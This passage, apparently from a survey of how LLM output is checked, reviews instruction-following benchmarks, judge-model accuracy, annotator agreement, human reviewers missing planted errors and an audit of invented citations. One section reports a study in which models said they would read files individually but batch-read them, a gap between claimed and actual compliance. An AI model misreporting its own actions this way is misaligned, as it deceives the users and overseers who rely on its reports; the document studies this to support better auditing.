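If the summary mentions "the Swiss maker of the drug" but is otherwise fine, it meets 75% of the checklist but fails the strict rule, which requires every answer to be yes. The result also depends on the wording of the last question, since the phrase would pass if the question were "Does the summary avoid naming the sponsor?" Whoever writes the checklist therefore has to decide what the instruction means before the judge sees any output.

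*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares several benchmarks of this type, including two from 2024. People wrote InFoBench's 500 prompts and their checklists. FollowBench has 1,852 prompts, but its checklists are synthetic. *AdvancedIF* itself has 1,645 conversations, and for each one an expert wrote the final request and a checklist of up to 20 questions. The instructions may be in that request, in earlier turns, or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation.

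OpenAI's o3-mini judged each item separately, and a response passed only if it met all of them. In November 2025, GPT-5 passed 87% of the single complex requests, 74% of those with instructions from earlier turns, and 73% of those with system prompts. These scores probably understate how well models follow ordinary requests, because He and colleagues kept only prompts that a model had already failed.

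A strict score also magnifies the judge's mistakes. The single requests have 7.4 checklist items on average. If a judge wrongly fails 2% of the items that a response meets, and its mistakes are independent, a perfect model would pass about 86% of the time (0.98^7.4). GPT-5's 87% could therefore reflect the judge's errors as much as the model's. A lenient judge would instead raise the score.

*VCIFBench* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports both scores for 306 instructions about short videos. GPT-5.4 met 87% of the individual constraints but met all of them in only 52% of its responses. Three quarters of its failed responses broke just one constraint. It met 95% of the constraints on style but only 71% of those on content, such as which details of the video to include or leave out.

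Xu and colleagues combine code with judgement in their scoring. For a word limit, a judge model extracts the limit from the prompt and a program then counts the words. They also wrote 100 instructions that no response could satisfy. The models usually followed a set of requirements that could be met together without pointing out the contradiction, so a user can't rely on a model to report that a prompt is impossible to satisfy.

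### A weighted score for dropped conditions

A checklist can also give some requirements more weight than others. The score that Hao and colleagues propose for intent hallucination, in which a model drops or alters part of a request, has three levels of importance:

- **Mandatory:** place, time, subject and action
- **Important:** qualifiers and quantities
- **Optional:** anything else, including exclusions

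A language model extracts the constraints from the query and judges whether the response meets each one. The score is

CS = 10 × (total weight of the constraints met) / (total weight of all constraints).

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are 3, 2 and 1. The request for three explorers from Spain who sailed around the globe has three mandatory constraints (explorers, Spain, sailing around the globe) and one important one (three names), so the total weight is 3 × 3 + 2, or 11. A response that includes Magellan and correctly describes him as Portuguese by birth fails the constraint on Spain and scores 10 × 8/11, or 7.3, even though a check of its factual claims could find nothing wrong.

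Hao and colleagues treat this response as factually accurate. But Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition completed its voyage, so a stricter judge would also fail the action and lower the score to 4.5. The score depends on what the judge knows about Magellan, even though the constraints come only from the query.

Treating exclusions as optional also doesn't suit every request. Suppose the company's prompt has four constraints: summarise (action), the trial (subject), at most 60 words (quantity) and no sponsor (exclusion). With the same weights, a summary that names the sponsor scores 8.9 and one that is a few words too long scores 7.8, though the company may well consider naming the sponsor much worse.

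To test the score, people graded 1,000 responses. The mean squared difference from their grades was 0.50 for the constraint score and 4.72 for a judge that simply rated each response from 1 to 10. However, the graders calculated their own scores from the same list of constraints. The test therefore shows that GPT-4o usually agreed with people on whether a response met a constraint, but not that the list or the weights match what users want.

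The results show that fact checks miss many dropped conditions. Between 30% and 64% of GPT-4o's flawed answers to factual questions were factually accurate, depending on topic and difficulty. For the smaller GPT-4o-mini, the range was 47% to 85%. Hao and colleagues conclude that fact checks become less effective as models get larger, but by their own definition of the measure, these figures suggest the opposite.

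### How many violations a judge model catches

Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, built VIFBench to test methods of checking whether a text follows its instructions. It contains 820 English texts with labels for every constraint, and 429 of the texts break their instructions. Each instruction combines requirements that code can check, such as a word count, with a requirement on tone or topic.

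When GPT-4.1 judged each text as a whole, it caught only 82 of the 429 violations. It tended to estimate word counts instead of counting. The alternative that Su and colleagues propose, NSVIF, works in four steps:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that connects them.
2. The model decides which constraints need code and which need judgement.
3. It writes and runs a Python program for each constraint of the first type, and puts a short question to a judge model for each of the second.
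4. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the results.

For the trial summary, the formula might be J ∧ L ∧ ¬S ∧ (E → R), where J means the summary is valid JSON, L means it has at most 60 words, S means it reveals the sponsor, E means the trial ended early, and R means the summary gives the reason. If L is false, the formula is false and the system reports the word limit as the cause. If the trial did not end early, E → R is true regardless of R.

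The paper treats a compliant text as the positive case, so the table recalculates its results for violations. All five methods used GPT-4.1.

| Method | Violations caught | Sound texts wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole text | 19% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Optimised prompt with step-by-step checking | 90% | 44% | 69% |
| Three judge roles that debate | 73% | 15% | 84% |
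| Logical formula, with a judge for every constraint | 81% | 13% | 88% |
| NSVIF: logical formula, with code where possible | 95% | 5% | 96% |

Comparing the last two rows shows the benefit of using code. The poor result in the first row depends partly on the model. With the same simple prompt, DeepSeek-R1 caught about 88% of violations but also flagged 29% of sound texts.

NSVIF missed 23 violations, all because GPT-4.1 changed the text when passing it to the checking program, and the changed copy met the instruction. Using ordinary code to pass the original text should avoid this. Two thirds of NSVIF's 18 false alarms came from judgements of tone or topic. With GPT-4o-mini, NSVIF did worse than the simple judge because the small model misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. For example, it tested whether a text was about education by searching for the word "education".

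VIFBench supports using code for every requirement that code can check, but it is a weaker guide to judging meaning. Its only requirements that depend on meaning are tone and topic, which Su and colleagues chose because they are the least subjective. A judge that recognises a cheerful tone may still miss an indirect reference to a sponsor.

Knowing which constraint failed also makes a text easier to repair. Su and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 detailed findings on nine instructions it had failed to follow, and it corrected all nine responses in fewer than five attempts. When told only that a response had failed, it did not correct three of the nine within 15 attempts.

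### Violations in business answers

*The Instruction Gap* (Tripathi, Allu and Ahmed, 2026) tested 13 model configurations on 600 queries from real business use. The models played roles such as an IT support agent, received relevant extracts from a knowledge base, and had to follow detailed rules on scope, format, tone and procedure. Violations ranged from 660 for GPT-5 (1.1 per answer) to 1,330 for Gemini 2.0 Flash (2.2 per answer).

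Tripathi and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to count the violations because it agreed best with people in a preliminary comparison. It was also one of the models tested and came third, with 731 violations, but bias towards its own answers may have lowered that count. The totals depend on how many rules a prompt contains and on whether the judge counts a persistently wrong tone as one violation or several, so they are not failure rates.

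Broken rules were much more common than unsupported information. The judge found unsupported information in about 18 of GPT-5's 600 answers (3%). Accuracy did not reliably indicate compliance. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet both answered 86% of the queries correctly, but GPT-4.1 mini had 1,077 violations.

### Work that leaves no trace in the text

Judging the text, however carefully, does not help with an instruction such as "read all three documents before writing". Here are two ways a model might produce the trial summary:

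| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the report | Read the report |
| 2 | Read the protocol | Write the summary |
| 3 | Read the appendix | Read the protocol |
| 4 | Write the summary | Read the appendix |

If everything in the summary comes from the report, both runs can end with the same text. A check that uses only the text must then give both runs the same result, although only Run A followed the instruction.

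Shin states a more general theorem, that no observer can use the text to recover the part of a model's behaviour that the text does not predict. This is nearly true by definition, and the proof assumes that the unpredicted part is statistically independent of the text. The theorem doesn't rule out useful clues, such as a summary that omits something found only in the appendix.

Shin asked nine people to classify 29 sessions from the text alone. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.13. The majority recognised none of the 15 sessions in which the model had followed the procedure. Random guessing among the three categories would probably have found about five, so the raters seem to have shared a mistaken expectation. Six judge models classified between 40% and 53% of the sessions correctly on average, above the 33% expected from guessing. Automatic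 scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate.

In the main experiment, six models had to read 50 files one at a time, but they also had a tool that could process the files in a batch. The table shows the percentage of files each model read individually, averaged over ten sessions for each framing of the request.

| Model | "Do NOT batch read" | "Deadline tomorrow" | "As a senior auditor" | "Check these files" |
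|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 31 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 70 | 60 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 48 | 62 | 0 |

Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which the model claims to follow the procedure minus the share in which it actually does. With the plain request in the last column, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure in all ten sessions but never did, a gap of 100 percentage points.

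The paper emphasises the zeros in that column, but an explicit ban on batch reading raised the figure to 90% or more for four of the six models. When Shin corrected the models once during a session, all 30 sessions that had begun with the plain request reached full compliance. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance from 0% to 75%. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap is structurally inevitable. The supporting theorem assumes that training rewards only the text, which would explain why training gives a model no reason to avoid a shortcut, but not why the model must take one.

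Compliance also varied between tasks. The models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of cases, but when told to find and mask personal data before analysing a document, they did so in only 4%. The masking task had no batch tool, so having one can't be the only reason models skip instructions. Shin suggests that training rewards written explanations but not the order of the steps. This is plausible, but no experiment varied what training rewarded. In a small pilot, two small models were trained on examples of compliant sessions. Their rate of choosing the right tool rose to 67%, but they still never completed the whole procedure.

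### Instructions about the reasoning

Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and a program can check this text if the provider shows it. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions with instructions such as to write in French, use JSON or avoid commas. It tested six open models twice, applying the instruction once to the reasoning and once to the final answer.

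The models followed the instruction in 15.6% of reasoning texts and 57.3% of final answers. A large Qwen3 model followed instructions most often in its reasoning, at about 25%, and followed them in 79% of its answers. No model ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capital letters, but DeepSeek-R1 always used the requested language.

Word-limit scores need a different baseline. Kwon and colleagues set each limit so that 20% of a model's reasoning texts would meet it without any instruction, so a model that ignored the limit would score about 20%.

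Training on examples of compliant reasoning raised one model's overall score from 11% to 27%. The study left out closed models such as Claude because their providers did not release the full reasoning, so their users could not run this check either. Even when the reasoning is visible, it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer, according to several studies that Shin cites.

### Rules for coding agents

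A coding agent edits files and runs commands, so it leaves more evidence than a chatbot. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 60 programming tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules, and ran every task three times. The rules covered things like testing a change or reporting it in a certain form. The researchers assessed each rule using the logs, the changed files and the record of the agent's actions, and left out rules that did not apply in a given run.

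An agent can satisfy a rule simply because it would have done the same thing anyway. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues ran tasks without the rule to see what models did by default, and used existing annotations where such evidence was missing. They then calculated a separate score for rules that go against the default.

| Model | All rules | Rules against the default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
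| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| StepFun 3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

All 12 models did worse on rules that went against the default behavior, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. About half of the verdicts concerned such rules, so Claude Opus 4.7 must have followed roughly 94% of the other rules. So a company that wants to know whether an instruction has any effect should also run the task without it.

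Even with a detailed record, code alone settled only 13% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.2 took part in judging the rest. In an earlier audit, people agreed with the judge 69% of the time. When another model replaced the judge, the two models' verdicts matched in only 62% of 116 cases, with a kappa of 0.16. The exact scores are therefore unreliable, but the finding about defaults does not depend on the judge, because the gap was even larger among the verdicts that code alone settled, averaging 13 points.

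In 77% of failures, the agent did not do something that a rule required. This is mainly because most rules required an action. Agents broke those rules only slightly more often (24% of the time) than they broke bans and upper limits (21%). A check that looks only for forbidden actions would therefore miss most violations.

Where an instruction appears also affects whether models follow it. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave nine older models conflicting instructions, and the models usually followed those in the system prompt, project files and user's message over those in the descriptions of tools and skills. Shin likewise found 26% compliance with the instruction to read files individually when it was in a tool description, compared with 65% when the prompt repeated it. A rule about procedure should therefore not appear only in a tool's documentation.

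### What a log must record

A log is useful for these checks only if the software that runs the tools writes it. A list of steps written by the model is just another claim that needs checking. To settle instructions like those above, the log needs to include:

- **Every tool call, in order, with its inputs and result.** Without the order, Run A and Run B look the same.
- **Actions inside scripts and by other agents.** A single call to a script might open fifty files or none.
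- **How much of each file the tool returned.** An agent that received only the first page has not read the whole report.
- **The state of the files before and after the work.** This shows whether the agent changed something it was told to leave alone.
- **The instructions in force and the tools available.** A rule about testing configuration changes does not apply if the configuration never changed, and counting it as met would inflate the score.
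- **What the model told the user.** A check can then compare the model's claims with its actions.

With such a log, a short program can check that an agent opened each trial document in a separate call before it wrote the summary. The program can't check whether the agent used what it read, so Shin planted errors in the files and counted how many the models reported. Reporting an error in the appendix is good evidence that the agent processed that part of the appendix. But the agent could have read the file in a batch call, so the auditor still needs the log to check whether it opened the file separately.

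## Studies of people reviewing model output

Most of the results so far depend on human judgement. Annotators label outputs as sound or faulty so that researchers can score a detector. They work from a written definition of a fault and have no other task, but they still miss errors, and their mistakes distort the detector's score. Reviewers, who read an output before anyone uses it, also miss errors. A doctor who approves an AI draft between appointments mainly wants to send the reply, and a mistake the doctor misses can reach a patient.

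### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers can seldom test annotators against a known truth, so they measure how often two annotators agree. Plain agreement is misleading when most outputs are sound. Two people who each call 85% of summaries sound at random, without reading them, will still agree on about 75% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 summaries:

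| | Ben: faulty | Ben: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: faulty | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Ana: sound | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 summaries, so observed agreement (p_o) is 0.90. Each calls 15% of the summaries faulty, so chance agreement is 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.745, and kappa is 0.155/0.255, or 0.61. If each had called half the summaries faulty and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.80.

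### How far annotators agree about hallucinations

*RAGTruth* (2024) reports only raw agreement, which is not corrected for chance. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects labelled each response independently. They agreed on whether it contained a hallucination in 91.8% of cases, and on the exact words at fault in 78.8%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of faulty responses in the question-answering part of RAGTruth at 29%. If both annotators had flagged 29% of responses across the whole collection, kappa would be about 0.80. The three people who judged 200 short answers for Janiak and colleagues also reached a kappa of 0.80.

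Agreement is lower on harder material. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, collected 660 summaries of passages on which automatic detectors had often given conflicting results. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked doubtful parts of the summaries as "unwanted", "questionable" or "benign". Benign content is unsupported by the source but true or otherwise acceptable to a reader. The claim of Japanese approval in the trial summary would be benign if the drug had been approved in Japan.

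Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows more than two annotators. Alpha was 0.75 for summaries that were either clearly consistent or clearly unwanted, and 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate class. Before the annotators discussed their disagreements, it could be as low as 0. Bao and colleagues attribute the low initial agreement partly to errors that even experienced people overlook.

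Published hallucination rates depend heavily on how borderline labels are counted. On these deliberately difficult passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49% of its summaries if only unwanted content counts, and in 84% if borderline content is included. It ranked fourth of ten models by the narrow count and seventh by the broad one.

Long documents are another difficulty. Chen and colleagues had 18 annotators label answers sentence by sentence against source material that averaged 9,300 characters. After two rounds of training with feedback, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time. That figure should have been about 92% or higher if their mistakes were independent, so the annotators seem to have found some of the same sentences difficult.

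Clinicians can disagree about whether an error is real even after it has been flagged for them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which ten clinicians decided whether an automatic judge's flags on clinical notes were genuine. Their agreement was 0.24 on Gwet's AC1, another coefficient that corrects for chance.

### Faithful labels on summaries with a false sentence

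Most test collections have one label per summary, and the usual rule is that one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected in *Averaging Bias* that annotators instead pass a summary if most of it is right.

Five open models judged every sentence in four collections. Each summary was then scored by the minimum of its sentence verdicts, which implements the strict rule, and by their mean, which gives partial credit. A summary with two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the mean. Human labels correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five judges in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

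A mistaken verdict on one sentence harms the minimum more than the mean, so judge errors alone could have produced this pattern. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the judges with a human annotator and found that the judges' error rates were too low to explain it. They also had a person re-examine 78 sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and 61 were unsupported. The share of summaries labelled faithful that contained a sentence all five judges flagged ranged from 2% in one collection to 40% in another.

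A detector that correctly flags such a summary is scored as raising a false alarm. Developers who choose the detector with the best score may therefore choose one that also overlooks single errors, such as one wrong patient count in an otherwise accurate summary.

### How label errors distort a detector's score

If labels are right 77% of the time, a perfect detector scores 77% against them. A detector that is right 90% of the time scores about 72% if its mistakes are unrelated to those in the labels. If the detector and the labels share mistakes, the score can be too high instead.

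Chen and colleagues measured how large this second effect can be. They scored a detector on test answers labeled by a judge model with nearly the same prompt, and its F1 was 0.93. Against the checked human labels, its F1 was 0.69. That score fell to 0.61 when they randomly flipped 15% of the human labels, and to between 0.64 and 0.68 when they instead replaced 15% with labels from dissenting annotators.

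Low scores on disputed passages also need careful interpretation. No detector exceeded 58% balanced accuracy on FaithBench in 2024, where guessing would score 50%, but Bao and colleagues had selected passages on which several of those detectors disagreed. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 84% for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-4o's score rose from 56% to 80% between the two papers, so much of the improvement came from different prompting.

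### Doctors editing AI replies to patients

In a 2025 experiment, researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory planted errors in drafts and watched professionals review them. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four drafts contained a serious error:

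- a misspelt medicine name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of the urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

Each of the four errors was missed by at least 65% of the 20 doctors. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited. Only five caught the ketoacidosis. One doctor caught and corrected all four errors, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

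Every doctor worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis when writing from scratch. The researchers suggest that seeing many sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. If so, the miss rate could be higher in practice, where serious errors are presumably rarer than 4 in 18. But a doctor who knows the patient and bears the consequences might read more carefully than a volunteer answering fictitious messages.

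Careful review takes up time that the drafts were meant to save. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study of 10,679 real replies in which doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer messages. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply, based on an analysis of 146,000 conversations with primary care doctors. For clinical notes, *For the record* reports an average of 4.5 minutes of editing per draft in a simulation.

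### Lawyers and journalists

A randomised trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, compared upper-level law students who worked with a tool that draws on legal sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. Both AI tools improved the quality of the work. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students with the source-based tool produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones. Because the trial had no planted errors, it measures the errors left in the students' work, not the share they caught. The tools also used different models, so it is hard to attribute the difference in hallucinations to the sources alone.

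People overlook errors in human documents too. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026) audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had ruled for the creditor because the debtor did not respond. In 37 cases, the papers contained errors that needed correcting before judgment, and four had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether. Some of the false citations in court filings had also passed a lawyer's review, but a filing doesn't show how closely anyone read it.

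The evidence for journalism is a small case study, *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), in which professionals edited AI scripts for short news videos. Four of the six major errors and five of the eight minor errors in the edited scripts came from the AI. These figures count only the errors that remained after editing, so they don't show what fraction of the AI's errors the editors missed. In one script, a speaker offered to start "training my own railings", and the journalist said "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing" when asked about the phrase.

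### Over-reliance on automated advice

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. The journalist's remark is a mild example, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much starker one, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

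| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each drop reflects the help that correct suggestions gave, so the table overstates the harm of wrong suggestions compared with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy significantly below what they achieved alone. It also states that people defer more when advice is harder to check.

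Over-reliance isn't always this common. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the purest form of automation bias in about 7% of pathologists' cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, though there were too few such cases to detect a difference easily. Time pressure seemed to make the errors more severe, because people moved closer to the wrong suggestion.

All these experiments involve a diagnosis or a rating, and their findings may not apply to reviewing text. A person editing a reply can correct one sentence and keep the rest, but must first notice that the sentence is wrong. Good advice also does not guarantee a better result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own.

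### Linked sources

Showing reviewers the evidence is an obvious remedy. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI answer with its cited sources. They also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was right.

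Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The effect depended on whether a doctor thought that at least one source supported the AI:

| What happened | A source seemed to support the AI | No source did |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the AI's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 34% (17 of 50) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 35% (8 of 23) | 92% (23 of 25) |

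Chanda and colleagues conclude that apparent support makes doctors less able to resist wrong advice. They may well be right, but they did not assign the support at random. A doctor who already found a wrong answer convincing would probably be quicker to see support for it in a source. Some of the wrong answers may also have been more plausible than others. All the doctors saw sources, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse with the answer alone. Some of the improvement may also have come from considering the question again.

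The doctors still had good reason to look at the sources. By majority vote, the AI was right on 93% of questions where a source supported its answer and on 66% where none did. In the trial summary example, anyone who followed a link to the sentence that gives 214 would see that the figure of 412 doesn't match the source. But someone who only glances at a linked passage may take it as confirmation because it is relevant.

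### Warnings, highlighting, training and second reviewers

Explanations of AI advice do not always help people recognise when it is wrong. *AI Consilium* summarises a randomised study in which systematically biased AI advice reduced clinicians' accuracy, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

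*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments suggesting that explanations reduce over-reliance if they make checking easier, but not if they merely look authoritative. Procedures that force people to think before they accept advice also help. So does AI assistance in verifying claims, unless the AI is convincingly wrong, in which case people do worse than they would without it. Warnings that the model is uncertain change how much people rely on it, but they are useful only if they mark the replies that are more likely to be wrong. A doctor who saw a warning on every reply would have no reason to reread one in particular.

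FaithBench annotators missed errors even though they had a tool that highlighted the source sentences closest in meaning to any part of the summary they selected. Their agreement before discussion could be as low as zero. The tool did not mark doubtful passages, so annotators still had to choose where to look, and reviewers overlook errors at that step.

After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were still wrong about a quarter of the time. The experienced radiologists were misled by wrong suggestions less often than the inexperienced ones, but still more than half the time. Neither result comes from comparing trained people with similar untrained people, so training could help more or less than these results suggest.

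The evidence for a second reviewer is stronger, though some of it concerns older technology. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* counted the errors left in hospital documents after a professional transcriptionist edited them and again after the doctor signed them.

| Documents | Speech recognition | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
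|---|---|---|---|
| 75 discharge summaries | 3,892 | 195 | 163 |
| 83 office notes | 2,513 | 128 | 53 |

The transcriptionists removed 95% of the errors in both kinds of document. The doctors then removed 59% of the remaining errors from the office notes but only 16% from the discharge summaries. Most were errors in ordinary English, which are much easier to spot than plausible false claims. The results show that a dedicated editor can be very effective and that a doctor's sign-off afterwards may add little.

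Two reviewers also help less if they overlook the same things. If 75% of doctors miss the ketoacidosis, two independent reviewers would both miss it 56% of the time. If the draft's confident mention of a stomach bug misleads them both, the figure will be higher. Having the second reviewer read the patient's message before the draft might reduce this shared influence.

### What people report in questionnaires

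Surveys record what people believe and remember about their own checking, which can differ from what they do. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,503 people in the United States. Most knew that generative AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other websites. But the primary care doctors could also check, and most of them missed each error.

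*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India. Those who had come across invented citations reported checking more often. The experience may have made them more careful, or careful students may find more invented citations.

*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write notes of their consultations. Of these, 44% said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of it. These figures exclude errors the doctors didn't notice.

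The System Hallucination Scale measures how reliable a system seems to its users. Users rate ten statements from 1 to 5, covering factual accuracy, sources, logic, deceptive presentation and response to correction. The ratings are combined into a score from −1 to +1. In a trial with 193 people and 386 evaluations, factual accuracy scored 0.34, ease of verifying sources 0.18, and freedom from deceptive presentation 0.09. Participants therefore doubted the sources of statements more than their accuracy.

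The ratings were internally consistent but not necessarily accurate. Müller and colleagues did not establish the correct answers and have not yet compared the scale with any error rate. A fluent system that is often wrong could score well, just as 90% of the primary care doctors trusted drafts whose errors they had mostly missed. The scale can help show whether users feel able to check an answer, but it should not replace testing the answers.

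### Faults that people and judge models catch

Omissions are the clearest case where people may do better than a plain judge model. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that a lawyer can check a false citation against the record, but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research, because nothing in the draft points to it. This is true for someone who has only the draft, but reviewers usually know more. Fox and colleagues report that doctors in the primary care experiment caught about a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of other errors.

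Fox and colleagues tested judge models on clinical notes in which they had removed, added or altered a fact. The judges had the transcript of the consultation and scored each note for accuracy and completeness.

| Judge model | Notes with added or altered content flagged | Notes with an omission flagged | Sound notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main family tested | 59% | 5% | 6% |
| Second family | 91% | 20% | 2% |

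The first judge flagged notes with omissions no more often than sound ones. Rewording the question or taking several votes did not make detection usable. Detection improved when a model listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. One version found 25% of the omissions with 3% false alarms, and another found 37% with 6%. On real notes from commercial products, the same settings flagged 22% and 44% of notes in which earlier checks had found nothing, although some of those flags may have been correct.

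These detection rates are similar to those of the primary care doctors, but the tasks differ. Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50% of omissions in another study that Fox and colleagues cite. A reviewer could also use the method that helped the models, of writing down the main facts of a trial before reading its summary, though it may not help people.

When given the source, judge models seem better than hurried reviewers at finding added or altered facts. They can also check citations without tiring, but a person still has to check which of the errors they flag are real. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave GPT-5 search tools and excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. It found 84% of the errors, but its F1 of 55% implies that only about 41% of its flags were correct.

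A program can check a word limit or valid JSON better than a person can. For instructions about tone or indirect references to a sponsor, researchers score judge models by how often they agree with people's verdicts, so these tests cannot show a model doing better than people.

Fox and colleagues removed a fact's main statement from each of 33 notes but left a passing mention under another heading. The fact-by-fact model check with a 3% false-alarm rate flagged none of them. The researchers know of no published figure for how often people notice this kind of omission.

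## Audits of published texts and reports of individual failures

Experiments on reviewers show how often people miss planted errors, but not how many errors reach readers in practice. To estimate that, researchers have searched publicly available papers for errors and asked popular chatbots ordinary questions. Courts and journalists have also documented individual failures, some in enough detail to show how an error got past the people responsible for the text.

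### An audit of 111 million references

Checking whether a cited paper exists requires only a search, because public indexes list most academic works by title. Nobody has to prepare a correct answer, understand the subject, or obtain a source document, such as the trial report needed to check a patient count. A program can repeat the search millions of times.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three sites where researchers post work that journals have not yet reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of published journal articles. A reference counted as missing only if it failed every stage of the search:

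1. A program extracted the title and looked for similar titles in an index built from two large research catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It matched 95.1% of references.
2. A small language model removed entries that were probably not academic works. This left 2.33% unmatched.
3. The researchers extracted the remaining titles more carefully and searched again, which left 1.54%.
4. They looked for the rest on Google Scholar. A reference passed if there was a clear match, or consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title.

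The last rule is lenient, because an invented title can pass once enough papers have copied it.

Some real works also fail all four stages, for example because of a garbled title or a gap in the indexes. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how many references were invented without trying to decide which ones. The unmatched rate had been fairly stable until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so they used that earlier rate as the baseline for ordinary failures and counted only the later excess.

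Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are unmatched now. Among 100,000 new references, 1,400 would be unmatched, and about 400 of those would be invented. The method estimates how many references are invented but does not identify which ones. A journal that treated all 1,400 unmatched references as inventions would be wrong in about 1,000 cases.

| Collection | References searched | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
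|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million, from a random tenth of recent papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

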